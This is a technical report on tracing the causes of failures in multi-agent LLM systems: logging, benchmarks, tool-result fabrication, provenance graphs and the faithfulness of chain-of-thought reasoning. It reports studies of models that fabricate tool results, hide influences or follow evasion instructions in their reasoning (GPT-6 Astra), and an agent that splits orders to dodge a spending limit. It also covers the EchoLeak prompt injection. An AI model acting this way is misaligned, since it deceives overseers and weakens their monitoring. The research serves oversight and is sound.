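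Zhu and Pu retested 218 of the TraceElephant failures with five newer models. The models found 9.6 to 24.3 percent of the decisive steps when the text was in place, and none when all of it was redacted. Zhu and Pu also shortened each request to 3,000 characters by cutting out its middle, which might have lowered the scores with text in place. Because they redacted inputs, outputs and tool results together, the retest doesn't show which of these the models needed.

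### A wrong reference planted early

Zhu and Pu built TelemetrySuffBench to separate the fields. It has 312 generated traces, 216 with a planted fault and 96 without. In each run, a chain of components must update one data record. The components pass along a label for that record, and a registry maps each label to a data record.

The wrong label also exists in the registry, so the later component that uses it gets no error. In the purchase, an equivalent fault would be a planner writing "latest quote" instead of "agreed quote". Both quotes exist, and every later agent would correctly look up the one it was told to use.

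With the full trace, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol found the step that introduced the wrong label in 97.2 percent of the faulty runs. GPT-5.5 found it in 90.3 percent, DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 84.7 percent and Qwen 3.7 Max in 33.8 percent.

Zhu and Pu then showed the models two reduced versions of the same traces. One kept only metadata such as component names, statuses, tool names and arguments, and which step called which. The other kept only fields with a direct counterpart in the OpenTelemetry conventions. They scored detection with F1, which is 100 percent when there are no missed failures or false alarms. A model that always answered "failed" would score about 82 percent. With either reduced version, all five models scored between 99.5 and 100 percent, but none found the origin of the failure in more than 0.5 percent of the faulty runs. About 98 percent of their answers named the symptom,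 which was the update to the wrong data record.

Zhu and Pu divided the full trace into seven groups of fields and removed them one at a time to find out which fields affected accuracy. With the full trace, step accuracy on the 144 faulty runs used for this test ranged from 40.3 to 100 percent, depending on the model.

| Group of fields | What it contains | Step accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
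| Decision | The label that a component chose | 0% |
| Provenance | The registry and any retrieved documents | 9.0–66.0% |
| Verifier | The expected and actual data record | 39.6–99.3% |
| Final status | Success or failure, error text | 41.0–100% |
| Relations | Which step called or depended on which | 56.2–100% |
| Tools and state | Inputs, outputs, tool arguments and results, memory operations | 81.2–100% |
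| Identity | Names and types of components, tool names | 5.6–61.8%, with relations, tools and state, and final status also missing |

Without the decision group, no model found any origins. Removing provenance lowered accuracy by between 19 and 80 percentage points. Qwen had the smallest drop, but it had found only 40.3 percent of origins before the removal, so its accuracy fell by about half. DeepSeek's accuracy started at 88.9 percent and fell by 79.9 points.

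Identity matters because it connects a decision to a component. Models given only the decision, provenance and verifier groups found at most 61.8 percent of the origins. With identity added, every model found at least 86.1 percent. These four groups together were nearly as useful as the whole trace, except for Qwen, which did much better with the four groups alone. Models given only the tools and state, verifier and final status groups found none of the origins, even though those groups describe the consequences of the fault in detail.

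### What identical records rule out

Accuracy falls to zero for two reasons, only one of which is missing information. The faulty runs come in pairs, and the two runs in each pair have different origins but identical visible records once the decision group is removed.

With $P(\tau)$ again for the visible record and $\omega$ for the true origin, take any method $f$ that always gives the same answer for the same record. It must give one answer for both runs in a pair, so it can be right about at most one of them:

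$$\mathbf{1}[f(P(\tau_a)) = \omega_a] + \mathbf{1}[f(P(\tau_b)) = \omega_b] \le 1$$

Each bracket equals 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Over many such pairs, no deterministic method can be right more than half the time. Guessing at random doesn't help, because raising the probability of guessing one origin lowers the probability of guessing the other by the same amount. If $k$ equally common origins leave the same record, the limit is one in $k$. In the bolts example, four causes leave the same log of outputs, so an investigator with only that log can expect to be right for only one of the four causes.

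The limit is higher when some causes are more common than others. If old price pages caused nine in ten of the firm's wrong orders, always blaming the web tool would be right nine times in ten. That might be good enough for deciding what to repair first, but it would be a poor basis for billing the tool's supplier for a particular order, because the firm would also blame the tool for the one wrong order in ten that had another cause.

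Missing information can therefore explain the fall in accuracy only as far as 50 percent. The rest came from the models' habit of naming the step where the label first took effect, which they did in 98.1 percent of their answers. That step was never the origin. Zhu and Pu repeated the test with GPT-5.6 Sol on a second kind of fault, in which a component accepts evidence that it should have checked against other evidence. Without the decision group, the records of these runs were identical in sets of five, so the limit on accuracy was 20 percent. The model found 23 of 25 origins with the full trace and none without the decision group.

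The same reasoning applies to detecting failures. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) simulated a customer-service desk and introduced one fault at a time into correct runs. Some faults left the agent's final reply unchanged, such as paying a refund without checking that the customer was eligible. A 14-billion-parameter model that read only the request and the reply flagged between 34 and 76 percent of these faults, depending on the type.

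The model flagged the faulty runs no more often than the correct runs from which they were made. In all 151 pairs, it gave both runs the same verdict, confidence and explanation. When the same model read every step and was told to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 correct runs. Testing a monitor only on failures could miss this problem, so Mohammadi recommends subtracting the rate at which it flags the matching correct runs from the rate at which it flags the faulty ones.

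Even when the model could read more of the record, including the final replies, and was told to check each step, it missed most of the promises that Mohammadi had invented and added to those replies. It caught one of the four every time and the other three only once in 42 runs.

### Naming a cause without evidence

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* uses the verdict "unresolved" when the evidence cannot distinguish between plausible causes. It recommends storing automated proposals separately from attributions that a person has signed. It also warns that combining several automated readers does not in itself make attribution reliable. More readers add no evidence if they all read the same ambiguous record.

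All five models that Zhu and Pu tested abstained on sparse ambiguous records, but on detailed ones two never abstained and the other three varied widely in how often they did. Zhu and Pu also tried a contrastive prompt, which told the model to rule out rival origins before naming one.

| Model | Named a cause without support, plain prompt | Named a cause without support, contrastive prompt | Abstained needlessly, plain prompt | Abstained needlessly, contrastive prompt |
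|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 12.5% | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.4% | 13.9% | 24.3% | 34.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 38.9% | 3.5% | 7.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The contrastive prompt raised GPT-5.5's share of correct responses, counting both correct origins and justified abstentions, from 74.1 to 86.1 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol gained only one point because it also abstained more often when the origin could be identified. The shares for DeepSeek and Qwen fell by about 12 points. In a new set of runs, the prompt reduced unsupported answers for every model except Qwen, so DeepSeek's 100 percent is not fixed.

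Worryingly, the models were more willing to answer when the records were more detailed, even though the added detail covered only what happened afterwards and did not help distinguish the two origins. A firm that sends a model a long trace and gets back a confident paragraph about the research agent can't tell from the trace's length or the paragraph's tone whether the evidence supports it. The firm can check by first writing down the rival causes and then asking which field in the record would differ between them.

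### How far the planted faults generalize

Planted faults are useful because their origin is certain, but they seem much easier to find than natural ones. With full records, Zhu and Pu's five models found 33.8 to 97.2 percent of the planted origins but at most 24.3 percent of the decisive steps in TraceElephant. Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in *RecordRoute*, where a small trained model identified the exact step in 90.9 percent of runs with planted faults and 27.1 percent of the TraceElephant runs.

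Some of that second gap comes from sample size and run length rather than the kind of fault. Duan and colleagues had 6,257 injected failures to train and test on but only 218 natural ones. The injected runs also average about six candidate steps each, compared with 27 in TraceElephant, so even a random guess would be right more often on them.

The OpenTelemetry result is a fair guide to traces recorded with default settings, but it may not hold for traces that also capture content. Zhu and Pu's OpenTelemetry-compatible version is a conservative selection of generic fields, without the messages and tool results that a firm can opt in to record. With content capture on, a trace might include the message in which a component chose the wrong label, which is the decision content the models needed. Zhu and Pu used the same selection to represent OpenInference, whose instrumentation normally records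 inputs and outputs by default, so the near-zero result is probably weak evidence about OpenInference as people actually use it.

Removing the tools and state fields barely hurt accuracy. Four of the five models did as well as or better than with the full trace, and Qwen's accuracy at least doubled. This is the most misleading result in the table of field groups, because a firm that wanted to save on storage might conclude that it could stop keeping tool results.

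The experiment shows that tool results add little when the tools work correctly and the decision is on record. It doesn't show how much they add when a tool causes the failure, because every planted fault began with a component's decision. The tools worked correctly on the data record they were told to use, and none returned a false value. The registry and the final check, which belong to other groups, already showed what each label stood for and which data record had changed.

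Inputs, which are part of the same group, were unimportant in this test. This also seems to conflict with TraceElephant, where removing inputs lowered accuracy by 11 points. The likely reason is that TelemetrySuffBench records each decision in its own field. In a natural trace, an investigator has to infer what an agent decided from what it read and wrote.

### When only the tool result can decide

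The purchase can fail in ways that only the web tool's result would distinguish. Suppose the firm recorded the planner's question, which included the box size, along with every agent's answer, and has obtained the supplier's order record. At least three causes are still possible:

| Cause | Question to the research agent | Its answer | Supplier's order record | Web tool's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
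| Web tool returned an old price | Price of a box of 100 | €12 | 20 boxes at €18 | "Box of 100: €12." |
| Research agent misread the page | Price of a box of 100 | €12 | 20 boxes at €18 | "Box of 50: €12. Box of 100: €18." |
| Research agent invented a price | Price of a box of 100 | €12 | 20 boxes at €18 | Empty page |

The three cases differ only in the last column. In each, the firm has a record of the research agent's decision to answer "€12", but the answer is faithful to its source in the first case, a mistake in the second and an invention in the third. Token counts might reveal the empty page, because the research agent's next model call would be hardly longer than the one before, but they wouldn't distinguish an old page from a misread one.

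The tool result can be recorded in two places, as the tool's output and as part of the input to the research agent's next model call. Chen and colleagues counted tool logs as outputs, so even their least complete record kept the tool results that the proxy had captured. The 13-point drop in accuracy therefore comes from removing inputs and metadata while keeping tool results. A log of only the agents' messages contains less information than any of the four versions they tested, so a firm that relies on one could lose more accuracy.

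Several studies of invented answers also depend on tool results. *ToolFailBench* (2026) compares an agent's answer with what the tool returned. If the answer contains specific values that the tool did not return, the agent probably made them up. If the answer contradicts the tool and matches something the model probably learned in training, the agent probably ignored the result. Without the returned value, nobody can tell these two failures apart.

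*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) applies a similar test to refusals. If a tool returns an unreadable account balance, an agent might honestly say that the value was unreadable, or falsely say that it has no access to account balances. The agent withholds the number in both cases, so a reader can tell whether its explanation is true only by checking the tool's response.

A less demanding check requires only a record of whether a tool produced any output. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) marks a run as fabricated if the step logs contain no tool output but the final answer claims a result from a tool. This would catch a research agent that claimed to have looked up the price but never did, though not one that fetched the page and then reported a number that wasn't on it.

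Keeping the tool's result does not always reveal the error. According to *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), software can detect made-up answers that conflict with the tool's output, but it misses most answers based on cut-off data because they agree with what the agent received. If the web tool had returned only the start of the price page, "Box of", followed by "€12", the research agent's answer would match its source. To find the error, the firm would need to know that the page had continued.

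Models also miss bad tool results that appear in the trace. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Agentic Executions Fail*, injected ten types of fault into five agent applications and asked five models to rank the likely types from the traces. When a tool reported an error, the correct type was among a model's top three guesses in 23 to 25 of 25 runs. When a tool returned altered content without an error, the correct type was in the top three in 0 to 5 of 25 runs. Giving the models a fault-free run of the same task for comparison made them slightly worse at recognizing altered content, because a plausible wrong value looks much like a correct one.

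Those low scores may exaggerate the problem, because the models saw shortened traces with only a brief preview of each output, and the altered text may have been outside it. The strongest of the five did about equally well overall when given the complete traces, but that average covers all ten types of fault.

None of these studies measures attribution accuracy after removing only the tool results. Such an experiment would need failures in which the tool is sometimes at fault. It would also have to delete both the tool's output and the copy in the next model input, while leaving the rest of the record intact. No one seems to have done this yet, so it is unknown how much accuracy is lost when tool results are discarded. The loss could well be large, since more than half of the failures in TraceElephant began with agents that browse the web, edit code or otherwise deal with the outside world.

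## Internal state: context, memory, reasoning and model version

An agent's choice depends not only on messages and tool results but also on the instructions, memories and tool descriptions in its input, which need not appear in what the agent writes. An investigator with every message and tool result may therefore still not know why an agent placed a bad order.

### What to record besides messages

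| Item | How to record it | What an investigator can't tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Assembled context | Save each model request in its final form, after any cutting or summarizing | Whether the agent had the information it failed to use |
| Memory | Log each read and write with its text, its time and the run that wrote it | Whether an old or false note led to the action |
| System prompt | Save the full text, or a version number that points to an archived copy | Whether the agent followed a bad instruction or ignored a good one |
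| Tool definitions | Save the names, descriptions and parameters in the request | Whether the agent misused a tool or followed a misleading description |
| Model version | Save the most exact identifier that the provider returns, and the date | Whether the model changed between two runs |
| Sampling settings | Save temperature, other sampling limits, seed and reasoning effort | How far chance could explain the result |
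| Permissions | Save which accounts, tools and spending limits applied at that moment | Whether the agent could have done the right thing, and why it could do the wrong one |

The system prompt is text that the developer supplies with every use of an agent. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes how xAI's chatbot Grok began to bring up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations after xAI changed its system prompt in May 2025. A log of Grok's answers would contain these remarks but not the instruction that caused them.

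Knowing the model version can help show when behaviour changed without showing why. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and the model became overly flattering. OpenAI could offer only a tentative explanation, that several training changes which had each looked beneficial may together have caused the problem. A customer who had logged the date of each call could at least have matched the new behaviour to the update.

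Memory needs its own record because an entry can change after the run. If the research agent took "€12" from a note about an earlier purchase, and another agent has since corrected it, reading the note today will not reveal the mistake. The firm needs to know what the note said when the agent read it and where the note came from.

Permissions and the state of the tools are easy to overlook because they may never pass through the model. Ezell and colleagues recommend recording details such as the contents of a shopping cart before, during and after an agent uses it. In the original purchase, such a record could reveal a fifth explanation for the €360 charge, in which every agent behaved correctly. If the firm's account with the supplier already held 10 boxes from an abandoned order, adding 20 would make 30 boxes, which cost €360 at €12 each.

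### A summary that drops the box size

In a different version of the purchase, the research agent reads the price page correctly, and the planner gives the buying agent a complete instruction. The buying agent and the supplier's agent then exchange many messages about delivery dates. The conversation approaches the model's length limit, so the framework replaces the oldest messages with a summary.

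| Record | Text |
|---|---|
| Planner's message | "Order 20 boxes of 100 bolts, delivery by Friday." |
| Summary written by the framework | "Planner wants 20 boxes of bolts by Friday. Supplier offers Thursday." |
| Buying agent's next model request | The summary and the supplier's latest message |
| Buying agent's order | "20 boxes of bolts, delivery Thursday." |

The supplier's agent books its standard boxes of 50, and the firm receives 1,000 bolts instead of 2,000.

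The saved model request shows that the box size was no longer in the buying agent's input when it placed the order. A log of messages contains only the first and last rows, so from that log the agent seems to have received the size and left it out. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, removing records like the saved request made attribution less accurate. The buying agent may still deserve some blame, since it could have asked which size the planner wanted.

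The question "which agent caused this?" may also have no correct answer here, because the software that wrote the summary may not count as an agent. The firm should log summarizing as a separate step, with the original messages, the summary and the model that wrote it. If a model wrote the summary and the instrumentation covered that call, the trace will contain a `chat` span for it. If the framework cut off the oldest messages instead, it made no model call and may not have recorded a span. The firm could then find the cut only by comparing consecutive model requests.

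### Why the same input can produce a different output

To check whether the summary caused the wrong order, the firm could send the buying agent's last request to the model again with the box size restored. One repeat would prove little, because the model might have answered differently even without the change.

One reason is sampling. A language model gives every possible next token a score, and the software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. If $z_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature, the probability is

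$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose a model is choosing between two tokens, one that leads to "of 100" with a score of 2 and one that leads to "of bolts" with a score of 1. At a temperature of 1, the model chooses the second about 27 percent of the time. At 0.5 it does so about 12 percent of the time, and at zero the software always picks the token with the higher score. A seed makes the random draws repeatable, as long as the scores stay the same.

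The scores can change slightly because of rounding. Providers process many customers' requests together in batches, and the size of a batch can affect the order in which the hardware adds numbers. The hardware rounds as it goes, so the order affects the total. With three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total then rounds to 101. When two tokens have almost equal scores, such a difference can change which one the model picks. The model then continues from different text, so the rest of the answer can differ widely. A customer has no record of which other requests were in the batch, so even a temperature of zero and a fixed seed do not guarantee the same output from a hosted model.

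Providers also change models without renaming them. In *Lie to Me* (2026), Young measured how often reasoning models acknowledged a hint that had changed their answer, and found that DeepSeek-R1 did so 74.8 percent of the time. Yanda Chen and colleagues had reported 39 percent for the same model in 2025. Young suggests that more explicit hints and broader grading in the newer study could explain the difference, but that the hosted model may also have changed between the two studies. The records do not show how much each factor contributed. OpenAI similarly warns in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that its figures for older models may come from later versions than the ones it tested at launch.

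### The fields needed to repeat a run

To repeat one model call, the firm needs the complete input, including the system prompt and tool definitions, and the exact model version. It also needs the temperature, any sampling limits, the seed, the reasoning effort and the maximum output length. Young used the same temperature, seed and token limits for all 41,832 calls, so could document them once. A firm whose agents use different settings has to save those settings with each call.

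To repeat the whole run, the firm also needs the contents of memory at the start, the version of the scaffolding (the code that connects the model to its inputs and tools), the permissions, and either the saved tool results or a copy of the tools' state. Saved results are safer, because the firm can feed them to the agents without contacting the supplier or ordering more bolts. But they are not enough if the repeated run calls a tool that the original run did not.

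Because outputs vary, the firm should repeat the call many times and compare rates. Let $p_1$ be the share of repeats that leave out the box size when the model gets the faulty summary, and $p_0$ the share when the firm restores the size. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, use this quantity, which comes from epidemiology:

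$$R = \frac{\max(0,\ p_1 - p_0)}{p_1}$$

If the model leaves out the size in 90 of 100 repeats with the faulty summary and in 9 of 100 with the corrected one, $R$ is 0.9. At least nine in ten of the wrong orders under the faulty summary then depended on it, assuming that the other causes of the error are no more common with that summary than without it. That is a good reason to repair the summarizer. But as Bürger and colleagues point out, such an experiment can show an effect across a group of responses, not whether a particular response was affected. The order that actually went wrong might have been one that did not depend on the faulty summary.

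### Who receives the reasoning text

The chain of thought, the text a model writes before it answers or acts, may show why an agent made a choice, but customers of hosted models often don't receive it. If the firm could see that the buying agent wrote "no box size given, so I will order the standard one", it might not need a hundred repeats.

| What the customer receives | When | Value to an investigator |
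|---|---|---|
| Full text | The customer runs an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download | Can read and search all of it |
| Summary | The usual arrangement for OpenAI's hosted reasoning models | May lack the sentence that matters |
| Encrypted text | The customer's software has to pass earlier reasoning back to the model | Unreadable without the provider's help |
| Nothing | The model did not reason, or the service returned no summary | At most a count of reasoning tokens |

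OpenAI says in *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* that it shows users only summaries of the reasoning, for safety, and that the reasoning is discarded after each turn of a conversation while the inputs and outputs carry over. The encrypted form is for customers who do not want OpenAI to store their conversations. OpenAI does allow access to the full reasoning text of its open-weight gpt-oss models, as *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains. Anthropic and Google also returned summaries for their main reasoning models in late 2025, though either may have changed its terms since.

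OpenAI's o3 and o3-pro sometimes omit even the reasoning summary, particularly when a request includes tools, according to a reply in the forum thread *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*. Agents nearly always use tools, so this omission affected the customers most likely to need the summary. These are older models, and the reply mentions an improved process for GPT-5.

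Customers also influence how much reasoning there is to record. OpenAI offers reasoning effort levels from "none" to "max", depending on the model, and lower levels save time and tokens. A firm that chooses a low level to save money may also have less evidence.

The provider may have a more detailed record of an agent's reasoning than the customer does. According to OpenAI's system card, its internal monitoring of Astra covers the agents' full runs, including their chains of thought. After a failure, the fullest record of the buying agent's reasoning could therefore be held by a company that took no part in the purchase.

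### How often the reasoning mentions what drove the answer

Young tested how often models' reasoning text discloses what influenced their answers. Young gave 12 open-weight models 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with one that pointed to a wrong answer. One hint claimed that a Stanford professor favoured that answer, and another claimed that the model itself had chosen it before. Young counted a model as influenced if it switched to the hinted answer, which happened 10,276 times. Young then used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether the reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint.

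On average, models acknowledged the hint in 69.7 percent of the influenced cases, ranging from 39.7 percent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. They acknowledged hints about their own earlier answers least often, at 35.5 percent. These numbers depend heavily on how the responses are judged. A second method, which searched for key phrases and sent only the unclear cases to three other models, gave 82.6 percent for the same responses. For the professor hint, the two methods gave 53.9 and 97.3 percent.

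A simpler keyword search found signs of the hint in about 87.5 percent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 percent of the final answers. Young interprets the gap as suppression, but it could also arise because reasoning often restates the question and a final answer may be only a sentence long. A firm that keeps only final answers loses most of these signs.

*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found much better results when the model needed its reasoning to use the hint. METR gave three models mathematics problems that they could not solve, along with hints to the answers. Some hints were small puzzles. A model that answered correctly had almost certainly used the hint.

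In 21,272 runs with clues too complex to use without reasoning, METR found only three in which the model plausibly neither showed its steps nor mentioned the clue. A separate model that read the reasoning and the answer, but not the clue, correctly identified 99.3 percent of the runs that used a clue and 96.2 percent of those that did not.

METR counted a run as faithful if the text contained the main steps, even if it left out that they came from a clue. Models were unreliable at mentioning the clue itself, even when the clue was complex. In the purchase, the research agent's reasoning might likewise include a correct calculation of the price per box without showing that the starting figure came from memory. METR also used an unnatural prompt to make the models rely on the clues. This may have made them mention the clues more often, although attempts to make the models hide their reasoning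 had little effect on the results.

Bürger and colleagues found that a model's written reasoning can omit a factor that affected its answer, even when the model needs to reason to reach that answer. In one task, a model diagnosed thyroid conditions from a patient's details and laboratory results. They removed one detail at a time, sampled at least a thousand responses with and without it, and compared how often the diagnosis was correct. They kept only cases in which the model had less than a 1 percent chance of giving the correct diagnosis without reasoning, so the reasoning could not be justifying an answer the model already had.

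For Qwen3-8B, the patient's sex influenced at least 19 percent of these correct diagnoses, and a field called "query on thyroxine" at least 24 percent. The reasoning almost never presented either as a factor. A further test suggested that most of this influence worked through the reasoning rather than entering at the end. The largest model tested has 31 billion parameters, so the rates may differ for the larger models that firms usually buy access to.

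These results are compatible with METR's. A model has to work through a puzzle step by step, and it writes those steps out. But a patient's sex can slightly influence many steps without any of them being about it. Bürger and colleagues expect reasoning to become a reliable guide to a factor's influence when that factor requires many consecutive steps of its own, but they did not test this.

### The decline with GPT-6 Astra

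On September 3, 2026, OpenAI reported in *Safety overview: GPT-6 Astra* that its new model was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that an observer is less able to infer what the model did, and why, from the text it produces. OpenAI found that Astra has more control over its reasoning text and is less likely to include incriminating information in it.

Part of the decline appeared in tests where nobody asked Astra to hide anything. A second model read Astra's reasoning and answered questions about Astra's behaviour, and it did worse than it did with Sol at most lengths of reasoning. OpenAI attributes most of the gap to Astra's shorter and more often empty reasoning. The gap narrowed when Astra wrote more, but it remained in two of the tests. In one of these, on health questions, adding a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the reasoning gave what OpenAI calls an "independent-looking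 rationale".

OpenAI also told the models to follow arbitrary rules in their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. When the reasoning was between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, Astra complied in 60.9 percent of cases, compared with 16.1 percent for Sol and 1.7 percent for GPT-5.5. In one example, Astra followed an instruction to think about something else by describing a sunlit desk in its reasoning, and still answered a history question correctly. An investigator with only that reasoning could not tell how the model reached its answer.

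OpenAI adds that its findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks security and safety rules less often than Sol. OpenAI saw no sign that Astra can hide reasoning it needs for a task inside unrelated text, but still concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

Future models may write down less of their reasoning. Astra uses looped Transformers, which run the same network layers repeatedly and so allow more computation between written tokens. OpenAI is confident that this design does not explain Astra's greater control over its reasoning text. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts worried mainly about the precedent, because other companies might take the technique further until no readable reasoning remained. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) had already warned that models which reason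 in internal numbers instead of words limit what an observer can see.

### Evidence of intent, or testimony to check

The best argument for keeping reasoning text comes from METR, which compares it to a scratchpad. A model uses the text to remember and plan, so complicated misbehaviour should leave traces there even if the text is not an honest account of everything. For example, a buying agent that worked out how to split an order to stay under a spending limit would probably have needed several written steps. Those steps could show why it placed two small orders, which its actions alone would not. Investigators of the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face read the agents' reasoning for similar purposes.

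*CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) argues that a model's chain of thought often diverges from its real decision process, so it is a mistake to treat it as a way to interpret the model. It found that 16 of 42 medical AI papers did this. On this view, the chain of thought is an account of the decision that may be wrong, rather than a direct record of it.

The sceptics are right about single explanations, especially about what they leave out. If the research agent's reasoning does not mention that €12 was the first price on the page, that is weak evidence that the position had no effect. A specific statement is more useful, especially if the firm has kept the model's inputs and can check the statement against them. Suppose the buying agent wrote, "No box size given, so I will order the standard one." If its saved input also lacks a size, the statement matches the input, and the firm should look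 at the summary. If the input includes "of 100", the statement is false, and the fault is probably the buying agent's.

### What incident investigators need from developers

Ezell and colleagues ask what developers and the firms that deploy their agents should give to people investigating harm. They describe incidents as chains of causes rather than looking for one decisive step. These causes include system factors, such as training, the system prompt and the scaffolding, and contextual factors, such as the task, the tools and the available information. They also include cognitive errors, which are visible failures to notice, understand, decide or act. Ezell and colleagues say this term does not imply human-like thought.

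The missing box size has a cause of each kind. The scaffolding wrote a bad summary, the supplier's agent accepted an order without a size, and the buying agent failed to ask for one. Each cause needs a different fix, and the last two fixes would have been worth making even if the summary had been correct.

They separate what should go into every incident report from what developers should keep in case investigators ask for it:

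| Category | In the incident report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Redacted logs, or the relevant parts without sensitive data | Complete inputs and outputs of every model and other component, with times and identifiers |
| System | Public documentation, exact model and system version, non-sensitive settings such as temperature and seed | Technical documentation, and a log of changes to training and scaffolding for each version |
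| Tools | Name, version, possible actions, instructions and access requirements | Calls, returned data, errors, how the agent gained access, and the tool's state before, during and after |

For serious incidents, they also want developers to provide secure access to the same model version and runtime environment, so that investigators can reconstruct what happened. Logs alone are not enough, because a customer can save every setting and still be unable to repeat a run once the provider has withdrawn the model.

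Ezell and colleagues' case study is EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported in 2025. An email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data without any action by the user. From public information, they could tell that Copilot's filters had failed to stop the instructions and the harmful output, but not whether the model had mistaken the instructions for a genuine request or had recognized them as untrusted and complied anyway. They say investigators would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the outputs and the model's reasoning to find out, along with documentation of Copilot's defences and the later fix.

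The experiments on reasoning text suggest that even this might not settle the matter, because a model can follow an instruction without writing down why. Ezell and colleagues acknowledge that stated reasoning is not always faithful. Their case study shows which records were missing from the public account but does not test whether those records would have been enough.

Complete logs also contain private data and cost money to store. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping them for a limited period by default and extending it when an investigation begins. They would allow longer storage from the start for riskier uses, such as agents with access to online shopping accounts, which would include the buying agent. Without regulation, however, most of this depends on developers volunteering records that could show they were at fault.

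## Recording where each piece of information came from

A saved model request shows everything an agent received, but not which part the agent used. Suppose the research agent's request contained the planner's question, the text of a price page and a note from an earlier purchase. The trace shows when each arrived, but not which one the agent's "€12" came from.

### Order in time is not dependence

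A step in a time-ordered trace is not necessarily the result of the step before it. In the purchase, the buying agent's order would follow the research agent's answer even if the buying agent had ignored that answer and used some other price. When agents work in parallel, steps from unrelated tasks can also alternate in the log.

Wang and colleagues, whose survey covers 71 works, therefore leave "happened after" out of their list of relations. Items in their graphs have timestamps, but a link between two items needs evidence beyond those timestamps. If two items have no link, one may still depend on the other in a way nobody has established.

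### The PROV model

The World Wide Web Consortium's *PROV-DM* (2013), a general vocabulary for such links, predates language-model agents. It has three core types. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a car or an idea. An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity, an entity or another agent's activity. People and companies are also agents in this sense, so the research agent and the firm that runs it would both count.

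| Relation | Meaning | In the purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Used | An activity began to make use of an entity | The research agent's model call used the price page |
| Was generated by | An activity finished producing an entity | The model call produced the answer "€12" |
| Was derived from | An entity transforms, updates or builds on another | The answer "€12" came from the page |
| Was attributed to | An agent bears responsibility for an entity | The research agent is responsible for "€12" |
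| Acted on behalf of | One agent did work for another, which keeps some responsibility | The research agent acted for the planner |

Because an entity must have fixed aspects, the supplier's price page as it was in March and the page as it is today are different entities, even though they share an address. A record that contains only the address therefore doesn't identify which version the research agent read.

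Derivation is the relation the firm most needs and the hardest to record. W3C gives the example of an artist who mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas. The artist used the paint and produced a painting, but the painting does not derive from that paint. Use and generation are necessary for derivation but not sufficient, and PROV does not specify what else has to be true. Software can log a step's inputs and outputs, but someone still has to judge whether an output came from a particular input.

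### PROV-AGENT and the 3D printer

*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends PROV to prompts, responses and tool calls. It treats an AI agent as a kind of PROV agent, and each tool run and model call as an activity. A model call uses a prompt and a particular model, and generates a response for which the agent is responsible. If a tool run relied on a model call, the provenance graph links the two. The graph also includes ordinary computing steps, so an investigator can trace a measurement through a prompt and a response to a later result.

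Flowcept, an open-source system that collects provenance while a workflow runs, implements this. A developer adds one line above a tool's code, and Flowcept saves the tool's inputs and outputs each time the tool runs. A wrapper around the language model saves the prompt, the response and settings such as temperature. This first version identifies an agent only by a name and an identifier, so it would not show that someone had changed the agent's code between two runs.

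The test case was a metal 3D printing process under development at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. Sensors measure each printed layer, a physics simulation predicts the effects of different settings, and another program scores the options. An agent that uses GPT-4o then chooses one. Each choice is an input to the next, so one bad choice can spoil the layers above it. The live link between the sensors and the simulation was not finished, so Souza and colleagues ran their queries on a workflow that imitated the process. They showed how to retrieve:

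- everything behind a decision, back to the first input data
- the decision for layer 2, the scores available and the stated reasoning
- the prompt and response behind a surprising decision
- the later steps that a decision influenced
- the origin of faulty data and the results it affected

The preliminary evaluation shows that the graph supports these queries but doesn't measure how often they lead to the real source of an error. Because each printing decision uses the previous one, the full ancestry of the decision for layer 500 includes 499 earlier decisions and the sensor data from 500 layers, and someone still has to find the faulty item among them.

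### Nine relations in three tiers

PROV describes how things came to exist but does not compare their content. It cannot express that a page justifies a price or that an invoice conflicts with a price. Wang and colleagues define nine relations for agents. Three come unchanged from PROV, four are stricter versions of PROV relations, and two are new.

| Tier | Relation | When it holds | How to establish it |
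|---|---|---|---|
| From PROV | Use | The software supplied an item to a step | Log |
| From PROV | Generate | A step produced an item | Log |
| From PROV | Derive | One item's content is a transformation of another's | Judgment, or the agent's own report |
| Stricter | Depend-on | Without an item or earlier step, this step would have gone differently | Rerun or similar test |
| Stricter | Trigger | Without an item or earlier step, this step would not have happened | Log if the software starts the step automatically, otherwise inference |
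| Stricter | Update | A new version replaces an old one in the same place, such as a memory entry | Log if the store tracks versions, otherwise inference |
| Stricter | Invalidate | Later evidence of at least equal authority makes an item unusable, but the record stays | Judgment, or the agent's own report |
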